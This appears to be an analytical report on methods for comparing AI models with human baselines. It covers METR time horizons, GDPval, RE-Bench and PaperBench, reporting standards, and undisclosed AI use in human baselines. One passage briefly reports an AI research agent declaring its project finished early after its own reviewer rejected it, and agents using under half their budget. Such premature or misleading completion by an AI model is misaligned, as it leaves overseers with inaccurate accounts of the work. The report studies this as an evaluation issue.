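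Estimated times can distort the trend if they are wrong by different amounts for short and long tasks. Kwa and colleagues saw this when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs for which programmers had estimated the times. The estimates were too low for the easiest repairs, which probably made the horizons of weaker models look too short and progress look too fast. Horizons on that benchmark doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days on METR's own tasks for models from the same year. In METR's suite, the risk is greatest for long tasks, and so for recent models. A systematic error in the times for those tasks could make METR misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025, a point that METR's note on limitations credits to Tom Cunningham, a colleague.

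Changing the set of tasks also changed the results, as the 50% horizons in minutes show:

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR's revision lowered older models' horizons and raised newer ones', which shortened the doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR attributes this mainly to the new tasks having a slightly different mix of difficulty. Most models' horizons stayed within their original margins of error, but a reader who saw only the new doubling time could easily mistake the revision for an acceleration in AI progress.

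The enlarged suite soon became too easy as well. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved 14 of 19 software engineering tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time, according to a METR researcher's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. When a model fails so few tasks, it is hard to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. METR put Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, but Lee notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The choice of statistical method also matters more when there are few failures. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a curve-fitting mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier ones less. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

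On 20 November, METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. The new tasks include more open-ended ones and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

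Longer tasks solve one problem, but timing people on them takes many more hours of work. The original study used 2,529 hours of human work. Timing four people on a single task that takes a month of working hours, about 160, would need 640 hours, a quarter of that total. METR could estimate the times instead, but it can check an estimate properly only by having people do the task. On open-ended tasks, researchers also need to compare the quality of people's and models' work, because either can finish quickly with a poor answer.

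### Whose time the baseline measures

In *Against the METR graph*, a critique in the newsletter Transformer, Witkin objects that METR's results depend on an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of people. The sample is small, with about four attempts per task. Most baseliners had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, so other programmers might well have taken longer.

How much this matters depends on whether the bias is the same for short and long tasks. If typical programmers would take twice as long as METR's baseliners on every task, every model's horizon would double. The estimated doubling time would still be right, because all the points on a logarithmic chart would move up by the same distance, leaving the slope unchanged.

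ErnestScribbler tested this with larger errors. Changing all the human times by as much as individual people typically differ moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a four-hour horizon could be anything from 1.7 to 9.2 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, that equals moving a model about five months forwards or backwards along the trend. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Random error from having few attempts per task mattered less, widening the confidence intervals for horizons by 14%.

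A bias that grows with task length would be more serious. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger baseliners, who work faster than the people who did the easy tasks. If this halved the measured time for an eight-hour task, had no effect on one-minute tasks, and grew steadily in between, correcting it would add one doubling to the 8.9 between one minute and eight hours. Models would then have covered 9.9 doublings in the same number of years, so the true doubling time would be about 10% shorter than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and asked METR for the necessary data. The effect in this example is modest because the suite covers a wide range of task lengths, which is also METR's main defence of its trend.

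The baseliners' unfamiliarity with the work probably affects the horizons more. Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix a small set of problems in METR's own software and compared their times with those of the staff who maintain it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. A task that takes a contractor eight hours might take a maintainer between 27 and 96 minutes. Models solved these problems as often as METR's curves predicted from the contractors' times, but less often than the curves predicted from the maintainers' times.

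METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. New hires and freelancers are a reasonable reference group for self-contained tasks, and comparing models with them is fairer because the models haven't seen the code before either. But a company cannot treat an eight-hour horizon as equivalent to a day of work by its own experienced engineers.

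### Whether the tasks resemble real work

Witkin's other main objection is that METR's tasks are unrealistic, and Lee has the same worry about benchmarks. METR acknowledges that none of its tasks involves working with other people or AI agents, and that a single mistake has serious consequences in only a few.

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much messiness affects models' performance. They gave the longer tasks one point for each of 16 features of messy work, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or coordination in real time. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas they judged that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point reduced models' success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted. However, models improved about equally on messier and cleaner tasks. On tasks shorter than an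 hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. This is fairly good evidence that messiness lowers time horizons without slowing their growth, but only for tasks in the lower half of the messiness scale.

METR also found exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons differed greatly. For tasks that require looking at a screen and operating a computer, they were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. In a reply on Transformer's website, Witkin argues that this doesn't confirm the trend, because many of the human times in those tests are guesses, the tasks have similar flaws, and AI companies train their models intensively for these benchmarks. Witkin is right that the tests are not independent. A shared flaw that stayed constant would not produce growth, but training for the benchmarks could, if companies did more of it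 with each new model.

AI companies' internal records offer a more direct check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that AI agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks that take four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

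In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam uses such records to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. Naam puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the models' favour, and about 9 minutes at Google. The corresponding horizons on METR's scale would be 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, but forecasters extrapolated those from the models' scores on other benchmarks, and METR did not measure them.

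Differences between the people probably explain part of this gap. If the companies' estimates describe researchers who know the code, and METR's describe newcomers who take 5 to 18 times as long, the unexplained gap shrinks to a factor of about 2 to 8. Messier tasks could account for most of that. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Familiarity with the code is a weaker explanation for this slower growth, because it should affect the length of the horizon much more than its growth rate. But the finding covers only a few months at one company, and the mix of tasks that researchers hand to AI may have changed over that time.

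### Using people's own reliability as the standard

METR measures the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, regardless of how often people succeed at that length. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post in the same online discussion, proposes comparing models with the baseliners' own reliability. The post argues that a fixed standard understates progress, because a model that succeeds 40% of the time on a task most professionals fail may already be better than they are.

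Under this approach, a model's horizon is the task length at which its success rate drops below people's. Suppose people have a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope β of 0.4, while a model has a 50% horizon of 20 hours and a slope of 0.6. The model does better on short tasks, but its success rate falls faster, and the two curves cross at about 31 hours. They would cross at about 119 hours if the model's slope were 0.45, and at around 150,000 hours, or 17 years of continuous work, if it were 0.41. As the slopes approach each other, this horizon goes to infinity, so this kind of calculation can produce a figure of 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years.

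Such figures are useless as descriptions of what a model can do, and the post puts more weight on when models reach human reliability. A stronger human baseline moved that date from early to late 2026. This shift is fairly small, but METR's data are poorly suited to measuring people's reliability. The bonuses rewarded speed as well as success, and some failures had little to do with ability. If people could have completed more tasks with more time or a better reason to continue, models would appear to match them too early. To use this standard properly, METR would need many more attempts per task and the reason for each failure.

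METR's note on limitations says that some tasks are worth automating only when a model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks in each band of lengths, more than the 228 in METR's whole 2026 suite. Fewer than 1% of those tasks would have to be faulty, because otherwise a model that failed only the faulty ones would not reach 99%.

### The shape of the curve

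METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian checked this by fitting a flexible curve to the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flat stretch could come partly from overhead, since a person may need ten minutes to read the instructions and find the right files whether the problem is easy or hard.

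Nguyen and Fithian's method predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's approach on all 12 measures they used, though some of the differences were small. It mostly changed the estimates for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new values fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. When they estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to human time, the rescaled results were almost identical to METR's chart. METR's chart therefore seems to rank and space the models well, even where its values in minutes are misleading.

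They also found that running a model repeatedly on the same task provides less information than METR's formula implies. If the attempts were independent, the runs would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of the sets, but this happened in 83%. Estimating horizons more precisely therefore requires more tasks, each with its own human completion time, rather than more runs on the existing ones.

The 80% horizon is particularly sensitive to errors in the curve. Random error in the human times can make the curve look flatter than it is, because it gives some easy tasks long times and some hard ones short times. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) estimates that this could inflate the inverse of the slope by roughly 6% to 11%. If the true slope in the earlier example were 0.66 instead of 0.6, the 80% horizon would be 56 minutes instead of 48, and the 50% horizon would not change.

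METR's formula also uses one slope for the whole curve, so better results on long tasks can lower the 80% horizon. If a model's 50% horizon rose from 4 to 6 hours while its slope fell from 0.6 to 0.4, its 80% horizon would drop from 48 minutes to 33. METR's note on limitations recommends a more flexible curve to anyone with a large enough benchmark. But the exponential trend in the 50% horizon doesn't depend on this formula. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *How to game the METR plot* points out that many other curves fit the success rates reasonably well and give the same trend.

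Forecasts are much less secure than the past trend. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four models of progress to the Time Horizon 1.1 data and found that they fit the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Even a simple exponential forecast depends heavily on the starting point. If the horizon starts at Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every 131 days, it reaches a month of working time (167 hours by METR's count) in mid-2027. Starting from the ends of that model's confidence interval, the date could be as early as summer 2026 or as late as the end of 2027. With the longer-run doubling time of 196 days, the central estimate moves to early 2028.

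## Comparing human and model scores and reporting the result

Baseliners' scores vary, and evaluators usually reduce them to one number before comparing them with a model's score. The choice of number can determine which side appears to perform better. The result also depends on how many attempts each side gets, how long they have and who marks the work.

### Average person, best person or group

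The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which collected human baselines from published work, lists two human scores for ARC-AGI-1, the first of ARC Prize's puzzle tests. The average crowdworker scored 77%, while a panel scored 98%, with a puzzle counted as solved if at least two members solved it. A model that scored 85% would beat the average crowdworker but not the panel, so it could accurately be reported as above or below the human score, depending on the baseline used.

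Pooling people's answers raises the human score even if no individual improves. Suppose five people each answer 60% of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote would be right 68% of the time, and at least one person would be right 99% of the time. A model that scores 70% would be well ahead of the average member and barely ahead of the vote, but far behind the share of questions that at least one member answers correctly. Real groups gain less because people tend to get stuck on the same questions.

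The best person's score depends on how many people the evaluators test. If scores follow a bell curve with an average of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 12 people will typically score about 76% and the best of 100 about 85%. Some published figures for top performers come from a single person. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%, while a computer science PhD student scored 40%.

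Two groups of experts can also score differently. The original experts scored 81.2% on GPQA Diamond, and PhD-level experts whom OpenAI recruited later scored 69.7%. The second figure is the better baseline because the first group's answers had helped select the questions, although that group's score of less than 100% suggests that the selection was not strict. The choice of baseline no longer affects whether the leading models outscore experts. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.3%, according to its official model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026). A model that scored 75%, however, would beat only the second group.

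### Best of several tries

A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries. Comparing that 97% with the success rate of people who had one try each would be unfair. A fair comparison would use the share of problems that at least one of ten people solves, or that one person solves in ten tries.

The mismatch can also favour people. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce the results of machine learning papers from scratch. For the human baseline, it recruited eight people who had or were studying for machine learning PhDs. Three people attempted each of four papers, and after a week only the one who had got furthest on each paper continued. On the three papers with complete data, these best attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1.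 The human figure is a best of three, whereas o1's appears to be an average over three runs. Using o1's best run would have narrowed the gap, though probably not closed it.

If evaluators use the answer key to pick a model's best attempt, they credit the model with a choice it could not have made alone. In *GDPval*, a test of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues avoided this by having GPT-5 choose among four of its own attempts without seeing the experts' verdicts. Anyone using the model could do the same, so the result fairly measures the whole system.

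Safety testers have good reason to count a challenge as solved if the model succeeds even once, because an attacker can also keep trying. In the cybersecurity tests in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model had between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and solved 11 of the 12 hardest by this standard. This scoring suits a question about danger, but it gives little evidence of whether the model is as dependable as a security professional.

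### Too few people

Suppose 12 people take a test and average 60%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of their average is 20/√12, or 5.8 points. For a sample of 12, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.2 standard errors either way, from about 47% to 73%. A model that scores 70% falls inside this interval, so the data don't show that it is better than the average person in the population, even though it scored 10 points above the average of the people tested.

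The same model probably does beat most individuals. Its score is half a standard deviation above the average, so if scores follow a bell curve, 69% of people score lower. This result estimates the share of people the model would beat, whereas the earlier one compares the model with the population average. The 69% is uncertain too. If the true average were 47%, the model would beat about 87% of people, and if it were 73%, only about 44%.

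Testing more people would settle the first question fairly cheaply. With the same average and spread, 18 people would put 70% just outside the interval, and about 60 would narrow the interval to plus or minus five points. Mercor's study of accountants had 12 participants, which is typical of studies that need qualified professionals for several hours each.

An interval that includes zero difference doesn't show parity either. To support parity, the whole interval has to lie within a difference that the evaluators regard as too small to matter. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares a team of AI forecasters with a team of professional forecasters on a scale where zero means equal. In the last quarter of 2024, the AI team scored −8.9, with a 95% interval from −18.8 to 1.0. In the next two quarters it scored −17.7 and −20.0, and both intervals were entirely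 below zero. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a more favourable assessment of recent models on a different test.

### Too few tasks

Tasks, like the people tested, are a sample. They are drawn from all the work the evaluators want to know about, and testing more people doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from using too few tasks. A model that completes 14 of 20 tasks scores 70%, but the 95% interval for its success rate on similar tasks extends about 20 points either way. With 200 tasks, it would extend about six points. Running the model again on the same 20 tasks only gives a more precise estimate of its success rate on those 20.

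Giving people and models the same tasks reduces this error, because a hard task lowers both scores. Suppose there are 20 tasks, and each side's scores vary by 30 points from task to task. If people and the model do different tasks, the interval for the difference between them extends about 19 points either way. If they do the same tasks and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, it extends about nine. Using the same tasks helps much less when the tasks that are hard for people aren't hard for models.

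PaperBench argues that counting only its 20 papers is misleading, because each is graded on dozens to thousands of separate criteria. These criteria make the score for each paper more precise, but they are not independent, since a person or agent who misunderstands a paper's method will fail many of them at once. The human comparison also covers only three papers, which is a very small sample of machine learning research.

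### Equal budgets and RE-Bench

Whether humans or models score higher can depend on how long both have to work. The best-known demonstration is RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine learning problems that METR introduced in 2024. One problem is to make a program run faster on a graphics chip. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours.

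However, each person worked for a fixed eight hours, as METR explained in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a revised version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues. The 32-hour human figure must therefore combine several people's sessions, presumably by taking the best of four. That is a reasonable estimate of what a company would get by having four people work on the same problem separately, but one person might achieve more in four days by building on the first day's work.

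PaperBench had longer individual attempts and found a similar pattern. OpenAI's o1 made nearly all its progress in the first hour. People started slowly, perhaps because they were reading the paper, but were ahead after 24 hours. The hours were still not quite comparable, because the participants worked part-time over four weeks and could think about the problem between sessions, while o1 ran for 36 hours without a break.

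Participants in both human baselines had access to AI tools. Those in PaperBench could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, and METR notes that AI tools may have raised the human scores on RE-Bench. This makes the agents' early lead more impressive than it looks, and the human lead at 32 hours somewhat less impressive. The effect was probably modest, because the tools of 2024 were much weaker than today's.

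Later RE-Bench results track model progress without new human sessions. Scores are scaled so that the starting code gets 0 and a human expert's solution gets 1. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, gives the best score as 0.61 at the end of 2024 and 1.13 a year later, when Gemini 3 Pro held the record. Google DeepMind's February 2026 model card reported 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. The card does not explain why its score for Gemini 3 Pro is 0.09 lower than Epoch's. That difference is about two-fifths of the improvement it reported between the two models.

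A score above 1 means that the model beat the expert's reference solution, not that it would beat people who had the same amount of time. On one task, for example, the reference solution cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 94, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cut it to 47. Someone with another day to work might have got below 94 too. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro 32 hours per task, split into 16 two-hour attempts, and counted the best attempt on tasks where the model had access to its scores. On the task that hides them, Google used the average, because the model had no way to identify the best attempt to submit. This handles repeated attempts carefully, but the published error bars reflect only variation between runs of the model. They leave out the uncertainty from having few people and only five of the seven tasks.

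Which model leads can also depend on the time limit. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a test of scientific programming, OpenAI's Astra had solved 49.6% of tasks after ten minutes and Anthropic's Fable 25.9%. Fable overtook Astra after about 31 minutes and was ahead at the end of the hour. A comparison with people would therefore depend on both the model and the time limit. These figures come from one-hour runs that the researchers examined afterwards, and a model told it had only ten minutes might have worked differently.

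Giving humans and models equal budgets doesn't guarantee equal effort. The two research agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) each spent less than half of their budget for running AI models. One declared its project finished seven hours early, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. When Starace and colleagues stopped agents from finishing early and changed their prompts, o1's average rose from 13.2% to 24.4% while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%, reversing the two models' ranking. Human baseliners usually have pay or bonuses to keep them going, so a fair test needs some equivalent for models. Its report should also state how much of the budget each side used.

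### Work that needs a judge

Much professional work has no answer key. GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, covers such work in 44 occupations, with tasks such as preparing slides, spreadsheets or legal documents. People with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a completed example for each. On the 220 public tasks, experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with the human example, both unlabelled, and chose the better one. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

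The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time, which Patwardhan and colleagues describe as approaching the quality of experts' work. The experts' work won the other 52.4% of comparisons. Because this measure counts ties in the model's favor, parity is above 50%. For example, if two equally good contestants tie 10% of the time, each wins 45% of the time and wins or ties 55% of the time. A report should give wins, ties and losses separately.

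Two human graders agreed on 71% of comparisons. If every comparison had a right answer and graders made independent mistakes, each would have to be right about 82% of the time to agree that often. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with people 66% of the time, which implies it would be right about 75% of the time.

Grading mistakes pull results towards 50%, so they raise the win rate of whichever side is behind. With graders who are right 82% of the time, a model that should win 30% of comparisons would appear to win about 37%. Claude Opus 4.1 was already close to 50%, so the correction would be only a point or so. This calculation assumes that graders are wrong 18% of the time on every task, which can't be right, because no model could then win less than 18% of its comparisons, and GPT-4o won just 12.5%. Graders presumably make most of their mistakes when the two pieces of work are close in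 quality.

Graders may also have recognised some of the models, despite the missing labels. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. This could have unintentionally biased graders' scores, downwards if they dislike AI writing or upwards if they find it polished.

A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work, they considered about 29% of it bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% that would have been dangerous or seriously harmful to use. They preferred the model's work after all in 23% of cases.

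GPT-5's speed advantage is much smaller when the time spent checking and redoing its work is included. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, while experts took 404 minutes on average, so it was about 90 times as fast. But an expert spent 109 minutes checking each result, and GPT-5 won 39% of comparisons. If the expert redid everything that failed to win, the average total would be 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. This calculation slightly understates the model's advantage because it ignores the time someone would normally spend checking a person's work.

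The main later criticism of GDPval is that its tasks give the model all the information it needs. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, raised this in November 2026 when it released a rival test called GDPx, according to Under30CEO. In one GDPx task, models have to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files from a fictional company takeover. The best model completed only 12% of the work overall, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. OpenAI's own data support the criticism. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context. But Under30CEO gives no human score for GDPx, so the 12% doesn't show how far models are behind people. Professionals new to the company might also do badly in eight hours.

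Newer results often leave out human scores. Google DeepMind's model card lists ratings on a version called GDPval-AA, which places models, but no people, on a chess-style scale. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 is 316 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, which means it would win about 86% of their comparisons under the standard chess formula. Patwardhan and colleagues had suggested replacing the human work with work from increasingly strong models, so that scores would never reach a ceiling. That works for ranking models, but it no longer compares them with people.

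### Placing people on a scale built for models

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. The method behind it gives every model a capability number and every benchmark a difficulty number, and adjusts both to fit the published scores. It can therefore compare models that never took the same test. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added people to this method by treating each type of person as another model. On its technical and scientific benchmarks, the groups came out in the expected order:

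| Group | Estimated capability | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 | Models passed this level in late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Just below Claude 3 Opus |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | Equal to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Just above GPT-5, at 2.81 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Forecast for October 2027 |

This method requires people and models to find the same things hard, and often they don't. In 2025 data from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, people read analogue clocks correctly 90.1% of the time and the best model 50.1%. The method would rate such a test as difficult because models fail it, and then rate people as exceptionally able because they pass.

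When the lab included all 38 benchmarks, the average person scored above the domain experts. Ordinary people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which used to be hard for AI, while the skilled generalists had mostly taken hard science tests. The lab got the expected order by removing eight benchmarks whose difficulty seemed to differ between humans and AI. This is defensible if the aim is to describe technical skill. But the order in the table is weak evidence that people and models share one scale, because the lab chose the benchmarks with that order in mind.

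Most groups also have only two to four scores. The top performer's level depends on one champion at GeoBench, a geography test, and the mathematician who scored 90% on MATH. That 90% came from problems of all levels, but the lab applied it to the hardest ones. One of the committee's scores is the rate at which finance experts agreed with each other, not a test score.

The lab projects that models will reach the top performer's level between May 2027 and March 2028. That range looks far too narrow given how little is known about the target. The starting point is also out of date, because the strongest model in the lab's data was GPT-5, which several generations have since overtaken. The rough order of the lower groups is more believable. To improve the scale, researchers would need to give the same people both easy and hard tests, including tests that are harder for models than for people.

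### What a report has to disclose

Readers can't check for most of these problems unless the evaluators publish the details. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, concludes that AI systems are matching or surpassing human experts in a growing number of fields. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know which experts took part, how many, and under what conditions they worked.

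McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned these needs into a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. If a developer uses a human baseline, STREAM requires three things:

- who the people were and how the developer recruited them
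- their scores, and any differences between their test and the model's
- how the developer got them to perform well, which would include pay, time and instructions

Under STREAM, a developer without a human baseline has to explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical, and offer another comparison. Developers should also report the number of test items, the agreement between graders, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the model's score. They should state what result would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they wrote that down in advance. They can withhold dangerous details if an independent body sees them and confirms this publicly.

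STREAM covers only how well a test is reported, so a developer could satisfy it by fully disclosing a poor baseline, such as one based on three students who were tired when tested. The disclosure would still be useful because readers could see that the baseline was poor.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) compared OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. All three reports were written before STREAM existed. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti had helped write the standard they were applying, but they invited each company to dispute the findings. None of the reports included a sample question, fully described how the testers had drawn out the model's best performance, or stated what would disprove its conclusions. The Gemini report met at most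 5 of 19 applicable criteria on any one test.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests, and the differences on the other three were small enough that they could have been due to chance. The original charts showed that the model was better than its predecessor, but not that it had matched or passed specialists.

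They disclose a flaw in their repair. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the model had to pick one correct answer, while the experts had taken a harder version that required every correct answer. This difference can change a result considerably. OpenAI had reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1 on the easier version, which suggested no progress, but on the harder version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

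Reporting was still brief in Google DeepMind's February 2026 card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The card gives a "human-normalised" RE-Bench score of 1.27 and concludes that the model is below the alert threshold for automating AI research. It doesn't give the threshold, so readers can't tell how far below it the score is. It also omits the margin of error, the time allowed and any description of the human participants. It refers readers to the longer Gemini 3 Pro report, which explains the 32-hour budget and the missing tasks but describes tests of the earlier model.

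## Keeping undisclosed AI use out of an unaided baseline

Some baseliners may use a chatbot without saying so. The supposedly unaided baseline then measures a mix of human and AI performance, so a developer can report the wrong human score even if it describes its baseliners in full.

### How AI gets in

Some participants paste questions into a chatbot and submit its answers, and some accounts belong to automated programs posing as people. Participants can also use AI by accident. Search engines now show AI-written answers above the ordinary results, so someone looking up a fact may read one. Many code editors suggest the next lines of a program as the person types, and a programmer who has worked that way for years may not think of it as using AI. Testers therefore need to name the features they forbid, such as those that write whole functions. Features that only underline mistakes are usually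 harmless.

Evidence that workers were pasting in AI output appeared within months of ChatGPT's release. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier on summaries written by people before ChatGPT existed and summaries written by ChatGPT. It labelled 33% to 46% of the 46 new summaries as AI-written, depending on how strict the cut-off was. This is weak evidence about other tasks, because the sample was tiny and chatbots are unusually well suited to summarising.

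Automated respondents are a newer concern. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes surveys automatically. It gives each question to a language model along with an invented age, income and education, tracks its earlier answers, and types replies one key at a time with plausible typos. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, simple questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. It named 95.5% of US state capitals when it posed as someone with a postgraduate degree, but 30% when it posed as someone who had not finished high school. In a human baseline, such a program's score would reflect the model's estimate of how well a person of that kind would do.

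In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing a survey from a link is much easier than keeping up a false account on a platform that checks identities and tracks behaviour over time. One author works for Prolific, which is such a platform, and another used to advise it, but the distinction is fair. Westwood showed that a program can complete a survey but did not measure how many programs are doing so.

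### How common it is

Automated respondents seem to be rare on the better platforms. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected automation in 11% to 16% of those on MTurk, but in 1% or fewer everywhere else. Prolific funded the study and supplied its detection tool, which outside researchers cannot examine, as Westwood complained to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

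Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, and published their tests. They tried 12 AI-detection tests on several AI agents and on 211 people in person, then kept the five that flagged many agents but few people. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% on MTurk. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group could be due to chance. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

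Real people who get help from AI are probably the bigger problem for a baseline. The most direct evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which used ChatGPT histories and Prolific records from 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. ChatGPT contributed to 1% of the 712,930 submissions they made between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of the participants had used it on a study at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

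That 1% is probably too low for an AI evaluation. Help was more common on longer and better-paid studies, and most human baselines are both. The data also leave out anything that took more than two hours. Sehgal and colleagues couldn't see use of other chatbots, and about three-quarters of participants used another AI service more than once a month. On the other hand, people who use ChatGPT every week presumably cheat with it more than people who don't.

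Studies of particular tasks have found higher rates. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025 and concluded that about 9% had submitted text they could not have typed themselves, despite measures to deter them. Those participants outscored the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) ran the same short survey about drones and privacy on two platforms. Its checks flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk.

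### How large the error is

Suppose people score *H* on their own, the chatbot scores *C*, and a share *q* of participants submit the chatbot's answers. The measured baseline is then:

*M* = (1 − *q*)*H* + *qC*

Suppose people score 50% unaided and a chatbot scores 90%. If 30% of participants copy the chatbot's answers, the measured baseline is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 90, or 62%. A model that scores 60% then looks slightly worse than unaided people, when it is ten points better.

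Copying from a chatbot lowers the baseline when the chatbot is weaker than the participants. If people score 80% and the chatbot 40%, the same amount of copying lowers the baseline to 68%. A model that scores 70% then appears to beat people, though it scores ten points below what they achieve unaided. This would have applied to ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, when leading models scored under 1%, if ARC Prize had tested people online instead of in person.

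The error equals *q*(*C* − *H*), so it is proportional to both the amount of copying and the gap between the chatbot's score and people's. The table applies the published rates to a test on which the chatbot scores 40 points higher than people.

| Study | Platform | Share with AI help | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific | 1% | 0.4 |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific | 8% | 3.2 |
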